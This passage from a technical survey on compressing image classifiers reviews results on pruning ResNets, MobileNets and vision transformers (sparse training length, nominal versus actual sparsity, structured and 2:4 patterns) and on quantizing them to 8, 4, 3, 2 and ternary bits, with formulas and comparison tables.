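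The dense phases are also partly dispensable. Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026), in *AC/DC on a Budget*, followed individual weights in a 90% sparse ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. When the mask lifted, many of the returning weights were close to zero but had large gradients, so they grew quickly and could displace other weights from the next mask. Some of the weights kept at the end also had to change sign during training. Most had reached their final sign during the warm-up, and the later changes happened mainly in dense phases. Nittala and colleagues therefore replaced the later dense phases with phases that train the current mask plus a small fraction of the removed weights, those with the largest gradients. On ImageNet this method matched AC/DC with less computation, which suggests that removed weights need a chance to return but don't all need it at the same time.

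### Sparse networks need longer training

Most pruning experiments trained sparse networks for as long as dense ones. Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, found that this is too short. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AC/DC for different numbers of epochs and recorded the validation accuracy, the training loss and the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes:

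$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. A network that puts everything on one class has an entropy of zero, and one that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand classes has an entropy of 6.9. A network early in training usually has both a high loss and a high entropy.

The dense network was most accurate after 88 epochs and then got worse, a sign of overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training images that don't help with new ones. Networks with 80% and 90% sparsity did best at 250 epochs. Those with 95% and 98% sparsity were still improving at 500 epochs, the longest run in this experiment. After the standard 100 epochs, the 95% sparse network had about the same training loss and entropy as a dense network after 24.

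With enough training, the 80% and 90% sparse networks roughly matched the best dense network in loss, entropy and accuracy. The 80% sparse network was slightly more accurate than the dense one.

Kuznedelev and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA with a ResNet-18 that predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of each face. The dense network did best after 25 epochs, and the 95% and 99% sparse ones after 150. At their best, the networks up to 99% sparsity had nearly the same training loss, about 0.17. About 24% of the probabilities each one predicted were between 0.1 and 0.9. This share was higher only at 99.5% sparsity, where it was 26%.

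A longer AC/DC run contains more dense phases as well as more sparse ones, so these experiments alone can't show that sparse networks simply learn slowly. RigL, the method from *Rigging the Lottery*, avoids this problem by keeping the network sparse throughout training. It periodically replaces some small weights with removed ones that have large gradients. At 99% sparsity, ResNet-50 scored 61.86% after 500 epochs, 63.89% after 1,000, 66.94% after 5,000 and 68.5% after 10,000. Each doubling of the training time added roughly one to two points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off, but a hundred times the usual training still left the network 8.3 points below the dense one. At this sparsity, both slow training and a lack of capacity probably limit accuracy.

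Kuznedelev and colleagues then combined long training with a stronger recipe that included smaller images early in training and slightly softened labels. This raised the dense ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy to 78.78%. For each sparsity they tried four training lengths from 100 to 1,000 epochs and kept the best result, which may slightly overstate the accuracy.

With every layer pruned, the network scored 78.49% at 90% sparsity, 77.27% at 95% and 74.06% at 98%, losses of 0.29, 1.51 and 4.72 points. (The paper's own column of changes mixes percentage points with relative percentages. A fall from 76.80% to 73.00%, for example, appears there as 4.94, although it is 3.80 points. All losses given here come from subtracting the two accuracies.)

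AC/DC did better than gradual magnitude pruning and RigL at every training length. This may be because it changed its mask much more between phases, but it also uses more computation.

A dense ResNet-50 with half the hidden width scored only 69.8% after 1,000 epochs, compared with 77.5% for a full-width network that was 95% sparse. Dense networks overfit sooner, so the narrow one might have done better with a shorter run, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap of nearly eight points.

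More recent work has mainly reduced the compute needed for sparse training. *Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency* (2025) introduced a new way to choose which pruned weights to restore. After 100 epochs, its networks were more accurate than RigL's by 1.1 points at 80% sparsity and 1.3 points at 90%. After 500 epochs, the 80% sparse network was one point more accurate than the dense baseline.

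### Nominal sparsity and the weights that remain

Kuznedelev and colleagues also trained networks whose first and last layers stayed dense. Their 98% sparse network of this kind scored 76.60%, 2.18 points below the fully dense network. It differs greatly in size from the network with every layer pruned, so its score is not directly comparable with that network's 74.06%.

ResNet-50's last layer connects 2,048 channels to 1,000 classes, so it has about 2.05 million weights. That is 8% of the dense network and most of a very sparse one. With the ends dense, "98% sparse" means that the middle layers keep about 0.47 million weights. The two dense layers and the normalization constants bring the total to 2.58 million, or 10.1% of the original. By a plain count, the network is 90% sparse. The network with every layer pruned keeps 0.51 million weights, or 2%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.2%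 for 98% sparsity, which matches neither result.)

The ranking reverses when networks of equal size are compared. The network with all layers pruned to 90% has 2.60 million weights, almost as many as the nominally 98% sparse network with a dense last layer, and scores 78.49%, nearly two points more, after half as many epochs. The 95% sparse network with all layers pruned also scores higher than the nominally 98% sparse one, at 77.27%, with only 1.33 million weights. Keeping the last layer dense is therefore a poor use of weights if the aim is a small file.

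Leaving the last layer dense is much easier to justify if the aim is speed, because each of its weights is used in only one multiplication per image, while a convolution applies its weights at every position in the image. The nominally 98% sparse network needs only 9% of the dense network's arithmetic, compared with 20% for the network with all layers pruned to 90%.

Raising the nominal sparsity from 98% to 99% reduces the total only slightly, from 2.58 to 2.34 million weights. But it halves the number left in the middle layers, and accuracy drops by another 3.9 points to 72.70%.

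### Compact networks and vision transformers

Compact networks would be expected to lose more accuracy when pruned, because their designers have already removed much of the redundancy that pruning exploits. Kuznedelev and colleagues trained the first version of MobileNet for 1,000 epochs with AC/DC. Its top-1 accuracy fell from 72.74% to 72.49% at 75% sparsity and to 70.80% at 90%. The loss of 1.94 points at 90% is more than six times that of ResNet-50 with every layer pruned, although MobileNet was trained for twice as many epochs.

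The true difference is larger, because nominal sparsity overstates the share of weights removed even more here. The first convolution, the last layer and the filters that process channels separately all stayed dense, and the last layer alone has about a million of MobileNet's 4.2 million weights. The network must therefore keep about 1.4 million weights, or a third of the total, at a nominal 90% sparsity, and about 1.9 million at 75%. It still does far better than the MobileNet that Saikumar and Varghese pruned in one step.

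Vision transformers have mostly been retrained less thoroughly, and they lose accuracy at lower sparsity. The Base-size transformer in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* lost about seven points at 70% sparsity after only short fine-tuning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DeiT-III, a newer recipe for training transformers on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, a Base-size network stayed within a few points of the dense one at 70% sparsity but lost about twenty points at 90%. ResNet-50, by comparison, lost 1.77 points at 90% after 100 epochs of AC/DC. The architecture and the retraining may each explain part of the gap, and an AC/DC run of several hundred epochs on a transformer would help separate their effects.

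Larger transformers tolerate pruning better. *CORP* (2026) removes whole units from a finished DeiT in one step and corrects the remaining weights with a formula instead of further training. At 50% sparsity, the Huge model's accuracy fell from 84.97% to 83.24%, while the Tiny model's fell to 41.69%. The correction matters more when more is pruned. At 70% sparsity, it raised the Huge model's accuracy from 43.8% to 75.4%.

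*Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) pruned 427 million weights, half of the total, from a large version of DINOv3, a family of transformers that Meta trained without labels. A linear classifier on top of the pruned network scored 84.4% on ImageNet, 0.8 points less than before pruning.

### Channels, blocks and two weights in four

The results for ResNet-50 and MobileNet come from unstructured pruning, which can remove any individual weight. Ordinary processors multiply full tables of numbers very efficiently but gain little from the scattered zeros this leaves. Structured pruning suits them better, but it must remove some useful weights along with the useless ones.

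The most convenient pattern to remove is a whole channel, because removing a filter and the weights applied to its output leaves a smaller dense network that needs no special software. Ghimire, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration*, pruned channels early in training. At each step, their method tries removals in every layer, each large enough to save about 1% of the arithmetic. It ranks the filters in four ways, two based on their magnitude and two on their similarity to other filters in the layer. It then makes the removal that raises the loss least on a small sample of training images. After every 3% of savings, it trains the network briefly, and once the savings reach the target, normal training resumes.

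ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.48% to 75.85%, a loss of 0.63 points, when removing channels cut its arithmetic by 42.3%. It fell to 75.44%, a loss of 1.04 points, when the cut was 53.9%. Smaller networks lost more when their arithmetic was cut by about 42%, with ResNet-18 losing 1.92 points and ResNet-34 losing 1.25. An unstructured AC/DC network with 90% sparsity needs 82% less arithmetic than the dense ResNet-50 and loses 1.77 points after 100 epochs. Judged by arithmetic and accuracy alone, the unstructured network is clearly the better trade-off, but a standard processor realizes the savings from missing channels much more easily.

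Unstructured pruning can remove whole channels by itself. In the 95% sparse ResNet-50 that Kuznedelev and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, about 17% of the channels were completely zero, and in one late layer 80% were. They traced this to weight decay, which is routinely used in training and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once all of a channel's weights are zero, it receives no gradient, so they stay at zero even when the pruning mask is removed.

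Removing weights in blocks or at fixed ratios lies between the two extremes. Kuznedelev and colleagues also tried removing weights in groups of four. The 2:4 pattern leaves two nonzero weights in each group of four. Recent Nvidia graphics chips support this pattern directly, and Peste and colleagues showed that AC/DC can produce it if the sparse phases apply the rule to each group. The pattern removes only half the weights, and ResNet-50 can lose far more than that when they are removed individually, so accuracy should fall only slightly.

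Whether the pattern saves time depends on the network and the software. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) found that DeiT-B with 2:4 sparsity ran at 0.8 times the speed of the dense version on an A100 chip and at half the speed on the newer H100, probably because the supporting software suits the large layers of language models better than the smaller layers of vision transformers. With purpose-built software, *Realizable N:M Sparse Transformer Inference via Search-Kernel Co-Design* (2026) reports that vision transformers with patterns of this family ran more than 2.2 times as fast at comparable accuracy.

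### Baselines that don't match

A loss of one point can mean different things in different papers. *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers, which used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures. The most common pairing, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet appeared in 15. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The reported differences between methods were often well below one point, and changing how the same magnitude-pruned network was fine-tuned affected the result nearly as much as changing the pruning method.

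Researchers usually try to correct for unequal starting points by reporting the change in accuracy, but Blalock and colleagues showed that this isn't enough. They trained two copies of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with different step sizes, then pruned each copy in two ways, with a global magnitude threshold and with a separate threshold for each layer. The layer-by-layer method never beat the global one on the same copy. But the second copy pruned layer by layer lost less accuracy than the first copy pruned globally, so someone who compared those two results from separate papers would have picked the wrong method. A dense network's accuracy evidently doesn't determine how much accuracy it will lose when pruned.

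A method that loses less accuracy can still produce a less accurate pruned network if it starts from a weaker one. In the figures that Ghimire and colleagues collected for rival methods, FuPruner loses 1.18 points on ResNet-34 and their own method loses 1.25. But FuPruner starts from 73.32% and theirs from 73.90%, so their pruned network is half a point more accurate.

Raw accuracy can be just as misleading. The nominally 98% sparse ResNet-50 of Kuznedelev and colleagues scores 76.60%, almost the same as the dense ResNet-50 of Gale and colleagues, mostly because the newer training recipe also raised the dense network's accuracy by about two points. A fair comparison therefore requires the dense and sparse accuracies, the training time and the number of weights left. In the table, "ends dense" means that the first and last layers kept all their weights. In the MobileNet rows, the filters that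 process channels separately also kept all of theirs.

| Network and method | Nominal sparsity | Epochs | Weights left, in millions | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradual pruning (Gale and colleagues) | 80% | about 150 | 5.2 (20%) | 76.69% | 76.52% | 0.17 |
| | 90% | about 150 | 2.6 (10%) | 76.69% | 75.16% | 1.53 |
| | 95% | about 150 | 1.3 (5%) | 76.69% | 72.71% | 3.98 |
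| ResNet-50, AC/DC (Peste and colleagues) | 90% | 100 | 2.56 (10%) | 76.80% | 75.03% | 1.77 |
| | 95% | 100 | 1.28 (5%) | 76.80% | 73.14% | 3.66 |
| | 98% | 100 | 0.7 (3%) | 76.80% | 68.44% | 8.36 |
| ResNet-50, long AC/DC, all layers pruned (Kuznedelev and colleagues) | 90% | 500 | 2.60 (10%) | 78.78% | 78.49% | 0.29 |
| | 95% | 1,000 | 1.33 (5%) | 78.78% | 77.27% | 1.51 |
| | 98% | 1,000 | 0.51 (2%) | 78.78% | 74.06% | 4.72 |
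| The same, ends dense | 90% | 500 | 4.45 (17%) | 78.78% | 78.60% | 0.18 |
| | 95% | 1,000 | 3.28 (13%) | 78.78% | 77.70% | 1.08 |
| | 98% | 1,000 | 2.58 (10%) | 78.78% | 76.60% | 2.18 |
| | 99% | 1,000 | 2.34 (9%) | 78.78% | 72.70% | 6.08 |
| MobileNet, long AC/DC, ends dense (Kuznedelev and colleagues) | 75% | 1,000 | about 1.9 (44%) | 72.74% | 72.49% | 0.25 |
| | 90% | 1,000 | about 1.4 (33%) | 72.74% | 70.80% | 1.94 |
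| Base-size vision transformer (*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution*) | 50% | short fine-tuning | about 43 (50%) | 85.11% | 83.37% | 1.74 |
| | 70% | short fine-tuning | about 26 (30%) | 85.11% | 78.01% | 7.10 |

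## How few bits per weight and activation image classifiers need

Quantization can usually take an image classifier from 32 bits per number to 8 without further training, with a loss of about a point of top-1 accuracy or less. At 4 bits, common vision transformers lose one to five points, though training with the rounding in place can recover much of that. Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the size of the network, the precision of the activations and the amount of training used to recover accuracy.

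### Rounding to a grid

Uniform quantization replaces each number $x$ with one of $2^N$ evenly spaced values, where $N$ is the number of bits. Li, Karmann and Urfalioglu (2026), in *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation*, give the standard formulas:

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right) + z,\; 0,\; 2^N - 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = (q - z)\,\Delta$$

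The scale $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring grid values. The zero point $z$ is a whole number that shifts the grid to where the data lie. Clipping moves anything beyond the grid to its nearest end. The computer stores $q$ and recovers the approximate value $\hat{x}$ from it. To cover everything from the smallest value to the largest, the grid needs

$$\Delta = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^N - 1}, \qquad z = \text{round}\left(-\frac{x_{\min}}{\Delta}\right)$$

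If the rounding error $e$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\, de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step size, so it roughly quadruples the variance. The variance grows by a factor of 4.6 going from 4 bits to 3 and 5.4 going from 3 bits to 2, because the grid has $2^N - 1$ steps rather than $2^N$.

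The table shows how five weights that span a range of 0.9 are rounded. The zero points are 142, 8 and 2, and the stored whole numbers are in brackets.

| Weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.501 (0) | −0.48 (0) | −0.6 (0) |
| −0.14 | −0.141 (102) | −0.12 (6) | 0 (2) |
| 0.04 | 0.039 (153) | 0.06 (9) | 0 (2) |
| 0.19 | 0.191 (196) | 0.18 (11) | 0.3 (3) |
| 0.40 | 0.399 (255) | 0.42 (15) | 0.3 (3) |
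| Step $\Delta$ | 0.0035 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.0011 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| Error predicted by $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$ | 0.0010 | 0.017 | 0.087 |

At 2 bits, the weights 0.19 and 0.40 become identical and two others become zero, so very coarse quantization also prunes.

If weights are spread evenly over their range, rounding them to $N$ bits produces an error whose variance is $1/(2^N-1)^2$ of the variance of the weights. That is 0.0015% at 8 bits, 0.4% at 4 bits, 2% at 3 bits and 11% at 2 bits. The relative error is larger for real weights, because most lie near zero while a few large ones widen the range.

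Suppose a sixth weight of 4.0 joins the five above. The range grows to 4.5 and the 4-bit step to 0.3, so the original five weights round to the same values they did at 2 bits. Keeping the old 4-bit grid and clipping the outlier to 0.42 would preserve the accuracy of those five weights but give the sixth a large error. Li and colleagues start with a compromise that ignores the most extreme values when setting the range, then adjust the scale and zero point during optimization.

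### Scales for weights and scales for activations

A separate scale for each channel limits the damage from an outlier to its own channel. For weights, this is almost free. Leaving out the zero points, output channel $i$ of a layer is

$$y_i \approx s_i\, s_x \sum_j q^{W}_{ij}\, q^{x}_{j}$$

where $s_i$ is the scale of that channel's weights and $s_x$ is a single scale for all incoming activations. The processor adds up products of whole numbers and multiplies by the scales once at the end. If each incoming activation channel $j$ had its own scale, that scale would sit inside the sum and require another multiplication for every term. Most methods therefore use one weight scale per output channel but only one activation scale per tensor, meaning the whole table of numbers that enters a layer.

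Activations are also harder to quantize because they change with every image. The software can inspect all the weights in advance, but it has to estimate the range of the activations from calibration images. Xia, Pang and Sabir (2026), in *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models*, split the error in a layer's output into three parts:

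$$(W + \delta W)(a + \delta a) - Wa = W\,\delta a + \delta W\, a + \delta W\,\delta a$$

Here $\delta W$ and $\delta a$ are the rounding errors in the weights and activations. In the paper's ImageNet results for ResNet-50 without retraining, cutting the weights from 4 bits to 2 while keeping the activations at 4 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, from 74.29% to 70.73%. Cutting the activations to 2 bits as well lowered it by another 11.7 points, to 59.06%, although the network was already weaker before this second cut.

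### Rounding a finished network, or training with the rounding in place

Post-training quantization typically uses about a thousand unlabeled images. Its simplest form rounds every weight to the nearest grid value, but this isn't always best, because a layer adds up many products and their errors add up too. If all five weights in the example multiply an activation of 1, the exact sum is −0.01 and the 4-bit sum is 0.06, an error of 0.07. Rounding the weight 0.04 down to 0 instead of up to the nearer 0.06 brings the sum to 0.00 and reduces the error to 0.01.

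Learned rounding searches for such choices. The best-known version, AdaRound (Nagel et al., 2020), gives each weight a continuous variable between "round down" and "round up". It adjusts these variables to keep the layer's output close to the original on the calibration images, and pushes each one fully up or down by the end.

Quantization-aware training usually uses the full labelled training set, and the rounding makes gradient descent difficult. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient, which rounds when computing the prediction but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient:

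$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}}$$

The software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and updates that copy. Suppose one copy starts at 0.19 and each training step raises it by 0.005. On the 4-bit grid it rounds to 0.18 until the fifth step takes it past 0.21, when it starts rounding to 0.24.

This gradient is a crude approximation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StableQAT*, multiply it by a factor that depends on where the weight lies between two grid values:

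$$g = \frac{1 - A\sqrt{2}\,\pi\cos(\pi(u + r))}{1 + A\sqrt{2}\,\pi\cos(\pi(u + r))}$$

where $u$ is the weight divided by the step and $r$ is $u$ rounded to a whole number. With $A = 0$ the factor is always 1, which is the straight-through gradient. With $A = 0.21$, their default, a weight midway between two grid values keeps its full gradient, while one exactly on a grid value keeps only about 3%. The updates therefore concentrate on weights that are close to switching.

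The straight-through gradient also works for post-training quantization. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it to adjust vision transformers one block of layers at a time. Its comparisons suggest that the rounding method matters little. With the same measure of error and 3-bit numbers, seven transformers averaged 71.4% accuracy after 3,000 straight-through steps per block and 71.6% after 20,000 steps of learned rounding.

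The line between post-training methods and methods that train the quantized network has blurred. The post-training method of Li and colleagues adjusts all the weights together so that the quantized network's outputs match those of the original. This amounts to training, since it takes 24,000 steps on 10,000 images, or about 77 passes through them. But it needs no labels and finishes in one to two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

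### Eight and six bits

At 8 bits, post-training quantization is usually enough. PyTorch's 8-bit ResNet-50 loses only 0.21 points. Transformers are harder to quantize because they use functions that are hard to compute with whole numbers. These include softmax, layer normalization (which standardizes the activations for each patch and multiplies each channel by a learned scale) and GELU, a smooth variant of $\max(0, x)$.

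Levy, Teman and Pugachov (2026), in *TR-PTQ*, computed all of these with integers, for chips without floating-point hardware. They tested Tiny, Small and Base sizes of DeiT and of Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. They used 12 bits for layer normalization and 8 for everything else, with one scale per tensor, even for weights, and calibrated on 100 images. Accuracy fell from 72.21% to 71.39% for DeiT-T, from 79.85% to 79.27% for DeiT-S and from 81.85% to 81.40% for DeiT-B. The three Swin networks lost between 0.40 and 0.65 points.

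Much of the potential loss at this precision comes from specific operations rather than from rounding in general. A common approximation of GELU uses one constant for all inputs. When Levy and colleagues converted only the GELU function in DeiT-T to integers, this approximation lowered accuracy to 71.07%. Using a different constant for each of ten input ranges gave 72.13%, almost the original score. In layer normalization, a few very large learned scales forced coarser rounding on all the others. Softmax was much less sensitive. With its inputs cut to 4 bits, DeiT-B still scored 80.53%, though DeiT-T fell to 68.11%.

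How a network is quantized can matter more than two extra bits. Sun and colleagues converted DeiT-S to a simpler 8-bit format that standard graphics software accepts, and it scored 79.07%. Li and colleagues reached 79.43% on the same network with only 6 bits for weights and activations, using a more flexible format and more optimization.

### Four and three bits

At 4 bits there are only 16 grid values, and simple post-training methods often fail. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, DeiT-S had 34.08% accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) when quantized with PTQ4ViT (2022). RepQ-ViT (2023) reached 69.03%, but at 3 bits (W3A3) it left all seven transformers at chance level. Sun and colleagues' newer method reached 77.34% at W4A4 and 71.55% at W3A3, so the earlier failures were due more to the methods than to any hard limit on the number of bits.

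Their improvement comes partly from checking how an error affects the rest of the network. After quantizing a block, they pass its output through the remaining full-precision layers and compare the features just before the final classification layer:

$$L = \frac{1}{C}\lVert \hat{f} - f \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{NC}\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the list of $C$ final features, $y$ is the block's own output for $N$ patches, and the hats mark the quantized versions. The constant $\lambda$ is 2, and both terms are rescaled to start at the same size. At W3A3, the seven networks averaged 71.8% with only the first term, 70.4% with only the second and 72.8% with both.

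The losses at W4A4 ranged from 1.22 points for Swin-S to 4.84 for DeiT-T. At W3A3 they were three to five times larger, ranging from 4.60 points for DeiT-B to 15.73 for DeiT-T. The variance of the rounding error grows 4.6-fold from 4 bits to 3, so the loss seems roughly proportional to that variance. By this rule, losses at 8 bits would be below 0.02 points, far less than the roughly half a point that Levy and colleagues measured. This supports their view that something other than ordinary rounding causes most of the loss at 8 bits, although the two groups used different schemes.

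Low-bit networks also depend more on the calibration images. When Sun and colleagues calibrated on photographs from SUN397, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet, DeiT-S lost another 0.9 points at W4A4 and 3.6 at W3A3. An older method fell from 69.13% to 36.03% at W3A3. Li and colleagues replaced their calibration photographs with 100,000 images from an image generator, and DeiT-S lost only 0.1 points more at W4A4. (Neither group names any layers that stay at higher precision, but Sun and colleagues do include the softmax outputs among the low-bit activations.)

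Training with the rounding in place can eliminate the loss at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues report 73.08% for DeiT-T at W4A4, 0.72 points below their full-precision figure of 73.8%, and 69.80% at W3A3. Their Swin-T reached 81.98% at W4A4 and 81.02% at W3A3, both above its baseline of 81.0%. The extra training is a more plausible reason for the gain than the coarser weights. The size of the loss or gain also depends on the baseline. Levy and colleagues give 72.21% for DeiT-T and 81.35% for Swin-T. Against those baselines, DeiT-T gains 0.87 points at W4A4, and Swin-T loses 0.33 at W3A3.

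Convolutional networks of ordinary size behave much like the transformers. Xia and colleagues applied QDrop, a 2022 post-training method, with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) except in the first and last layers, which they kept at 8 bits. Top-1 accuracy fell from 69.77% to 67.83% for ResNet-18 and from 76.13% to 74.29% for ResNet-50. But MobileNetV2, a successor to the phone network MobileNet, fell from 71.88% to 58.57%.

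They also tried preparing the networks for rounding. They trained them for 80 passes through the full training set, adding noise that resembled rounding errors to the weights and activations, and then averaged the weights from the later part of the run. The network stayed in full precision until an ordinary post-training method rounded it. With the better of two such methods, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.45% to 75.97%, a loss of 0.48 points, and MobileNetV2's fell from 71.60% to 65.48%. This preparation takes less computation than full quantization-aware training, but it needs far more data and computation than calibration alone.

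### Two bits and fewer

With 2-bit weights and activations (W2A2), post-training quantization greatly reduces accuracy even in ordinary convolutional networks. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 17 points, and the original MobileNet scored 0.21%, about the same as guessing. Their preparatory training raised accuracy to only 60% for ResNet-50 and 4% for MobileNet at best.

Full training with the rounding in place helps more. With 2-bit weights and activations (W2A2), Chen and colleagues' Swin-T reached 75.86%, 5.14 points below its baseline, and their DeiT-T reached 56.31%, 17.49 points below. The refined gradient improved both results. LSQ+, an earlier method that uses the straight-through gradient, reached 70.21% with Swin-T and 54.45% with DeiT-T.

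Much of the damage at W2A2 comes from the activations, so several groups reduce only the weights this far. Ternary weights take just three values, $-s$, 0 and $s$. Choosing among three values carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information, hence the label W1.58A8 for ternary weights with 8-bit activations, although simple storage uses two bits per weight. Ruciński, Bonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *FTerViT*, use the rule

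$$\tilde{W} = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{W}{s}\right), -1, 1\right)$$

where $s$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For the five weights in the example, $s$ is 0.254, and they become −0.254, −0.254, 0, 0.254 and 0.254. Every weight smaller than half the average becomes zero. In one of their trained networks, 37% of the weights were zero.

A ternary copy of a full-precision transformer was trained to reproduce the original's class probabilities, for 250 passes through the training images and then 10 more at a lower learning rate. DeiT-S's accuracy fell from 79.86% to 77.47%, while its file shrank from 88.3 to 5.81 MB. The last 10 passes added 2.4 points. The same network, trained with the newer DeiT-III recipe on larger images, fell from 84.85% to 82.43%. Only minor parts, such as the biases and the numbers that encode each patch's position, stayed in full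 precision.

Earlier ternary transformers had kept three sensitive parts at higher precision: the layer that converts patches into activations, the layer normalization and the final classifier. Storing these at 8 bits would have raised DeiT-S's accuracy by only 0.81 points. Layer normalization has 0.09% of the weights but accounts for a third of DeiT-S's total importance on a gradient-based score. Setting the learned scales in layer normalization to 1 in the finished ternary network lowered accuracy from 77.51% to 0.17%. But a network trained with these scales fixed at 1 from the start reached 77.46%, so learning them added almost nothing to accuracy.

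Li and colleagues also produced W1.58A8 networks with their much shorter post-training method. DeiT-S fell to 70.13%, a loss of 9.72 points, compared with 2.39 for the network Ruciński and colleagues trained. DeiT-B lost less, falling from 81.80% to 78.07%. It scored almost the same at W3A3, 78.02%, so reducing the activations from 8 bits to 3 lowered accuracy about as much as reducing the weights from 3 bits to ternary.

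Binary networks, which allow only two values per weight, lose much more accuracy if their activations are binary too. In results that Ruciński and colleagues collected from earlier papers, a trained DeiT-S with binary weights and activations scored 40.9%, about half its original accuracy. A Swin-S with binary weights and a mixture of activation precisions scored 75.6%.

### Channels of unequal range

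Even 8 bits are not enough if channels with weights of very different sizes share one scale. In *Data-Free Quantization through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019), Markus Nagel and co-workers showed that MobileNetV2's accuracy drops to roughly chance level when each layer's 8-bit weights share one scale. MobileNetV2 filters each channel separately, and the weights in one filter can be far larger than those in another. If one filter's weights lie between −8 and 8 and another's between −0.02 and 0.02, the shared step is 16/255, or about 0.063, so every weight in the second filter rounds to zero.

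A separate scale for each filter would solve this problem, but Nagel and co-workers found a way to keep the single scale. The function $\max(0, x)$ lets a positive factor pass straight through, so we can divide a channel's weights (and its bias) by $s$ in one layer and multiply the weights that receive this channel in the next layer by $s$ without changing the network's output. If the channel's weights have range $r_1$ in the first layer and $r_2$ in the next, the choice

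$$s = \sqrt{r_1 / r_2}$$

gives both the range $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. If the next layer's weights for the two filters reach 0.005 and 2, the factors are 40 and 0.1, and all four ranges become 0.2. A second repair, bias correction, subtracts the average shift that rounding causes in each channel's output. Together the two repairs restored most of MobileNetV2's accuracy at 8 bits without training or images.

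Li and colleagues use the same idea for transformer activations, which also vary widely in range between channels. Before rounding, they subtract a typical value from each channel and divide by a factor, then adjust the next layer's weights and biases to compensate. This makes the activations easier to round with their single shared scale. It makes the weights harder to round, but they have a separate scale for each output channel.

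### Rotations that help and rotations that harm

Some transformer channels contain activations several times larger than the rest, and these outliers set the range for the whole tensor. A Hadamard rotation can spread an outlier over many channels by replacing the channels with sums and differences of them. For four channels, it multiplies the activations by

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

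A rotation turns the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. Building the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights keeps the output exactly the same when nothing is rounded.

But the rotation can also create an outlier, since (3, 3, 3, 3) becomes (6, 0, 0, 0). Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Fixing the Instability of Hadamard Rotations on 4-bit Vision Transformers*, found that this happens in the layer after the GELU function. GELU hardly ever produces values much below zero, so the channels don't cancel when the first row of the matrix adds them up. With $n$ channels, the first new coordinate is their sum divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If 1,536 channels average 0.1, that coordinate is about 3.9. In the four transformers Yang and colleagues examined, this coordinate set the range and wasted up to 2.2 of the 4 bits.

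With the scales of RepQ-ViT at W4A4, rotating all the channels together raised the accuracy of DeiT-S from 68.93% to 70.07% but lowered that of ViT-S, an ordinary vision transformer with the same layer widths, from 65.24% to 60.54%. Yang and colleagues then rotated the channels after GELU in groups of 64, which limits how much any one coordinate can collect. If the channels average 0.1, a group's sum contributes only 0.8 to a coordinate. This raised DeiT-S to 74.57% and ViT-S to 72.61%. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels before a full rotation worked about as well, but required a slow extra pass through memory. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by using random signs and not rotating the activations that come from GELU.

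The most extreme effect was in a version of DINOv3 that classifies photographs by matching them to class names. It scored 81.39% in full precision and 0.48% with 4-bit weights and activations. Adding a full rotation lowered the 4-bit score to 0.10%, while a grouped rotation raised it to 80.44%. The model's attention products, output projections and one sensitive layer in the first block stayed in floating point. Yang and colleagues also added grouped rotations to four post-training methods on seven ImageNet transformers, and accuracy improved in all 28 cases. 4-bit activations have a narrower practical benefit, because Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips no longer have the 4-bit integer units of the two generations before them.

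### Small networks

Small networks lose more accuracy than large ones at every low precision. With post-training quantization to W4A4, DeiT-T lost nearly four times as many points as DeiT-B. With trained ternary weights, DeiT-T lost 9.19 points, compared with 2.39 for DeiT-S. Networks also lose less accuracy on easier tasks. The ternary DeiT-T of Ruciński and colleagues lost only 0.09 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100.

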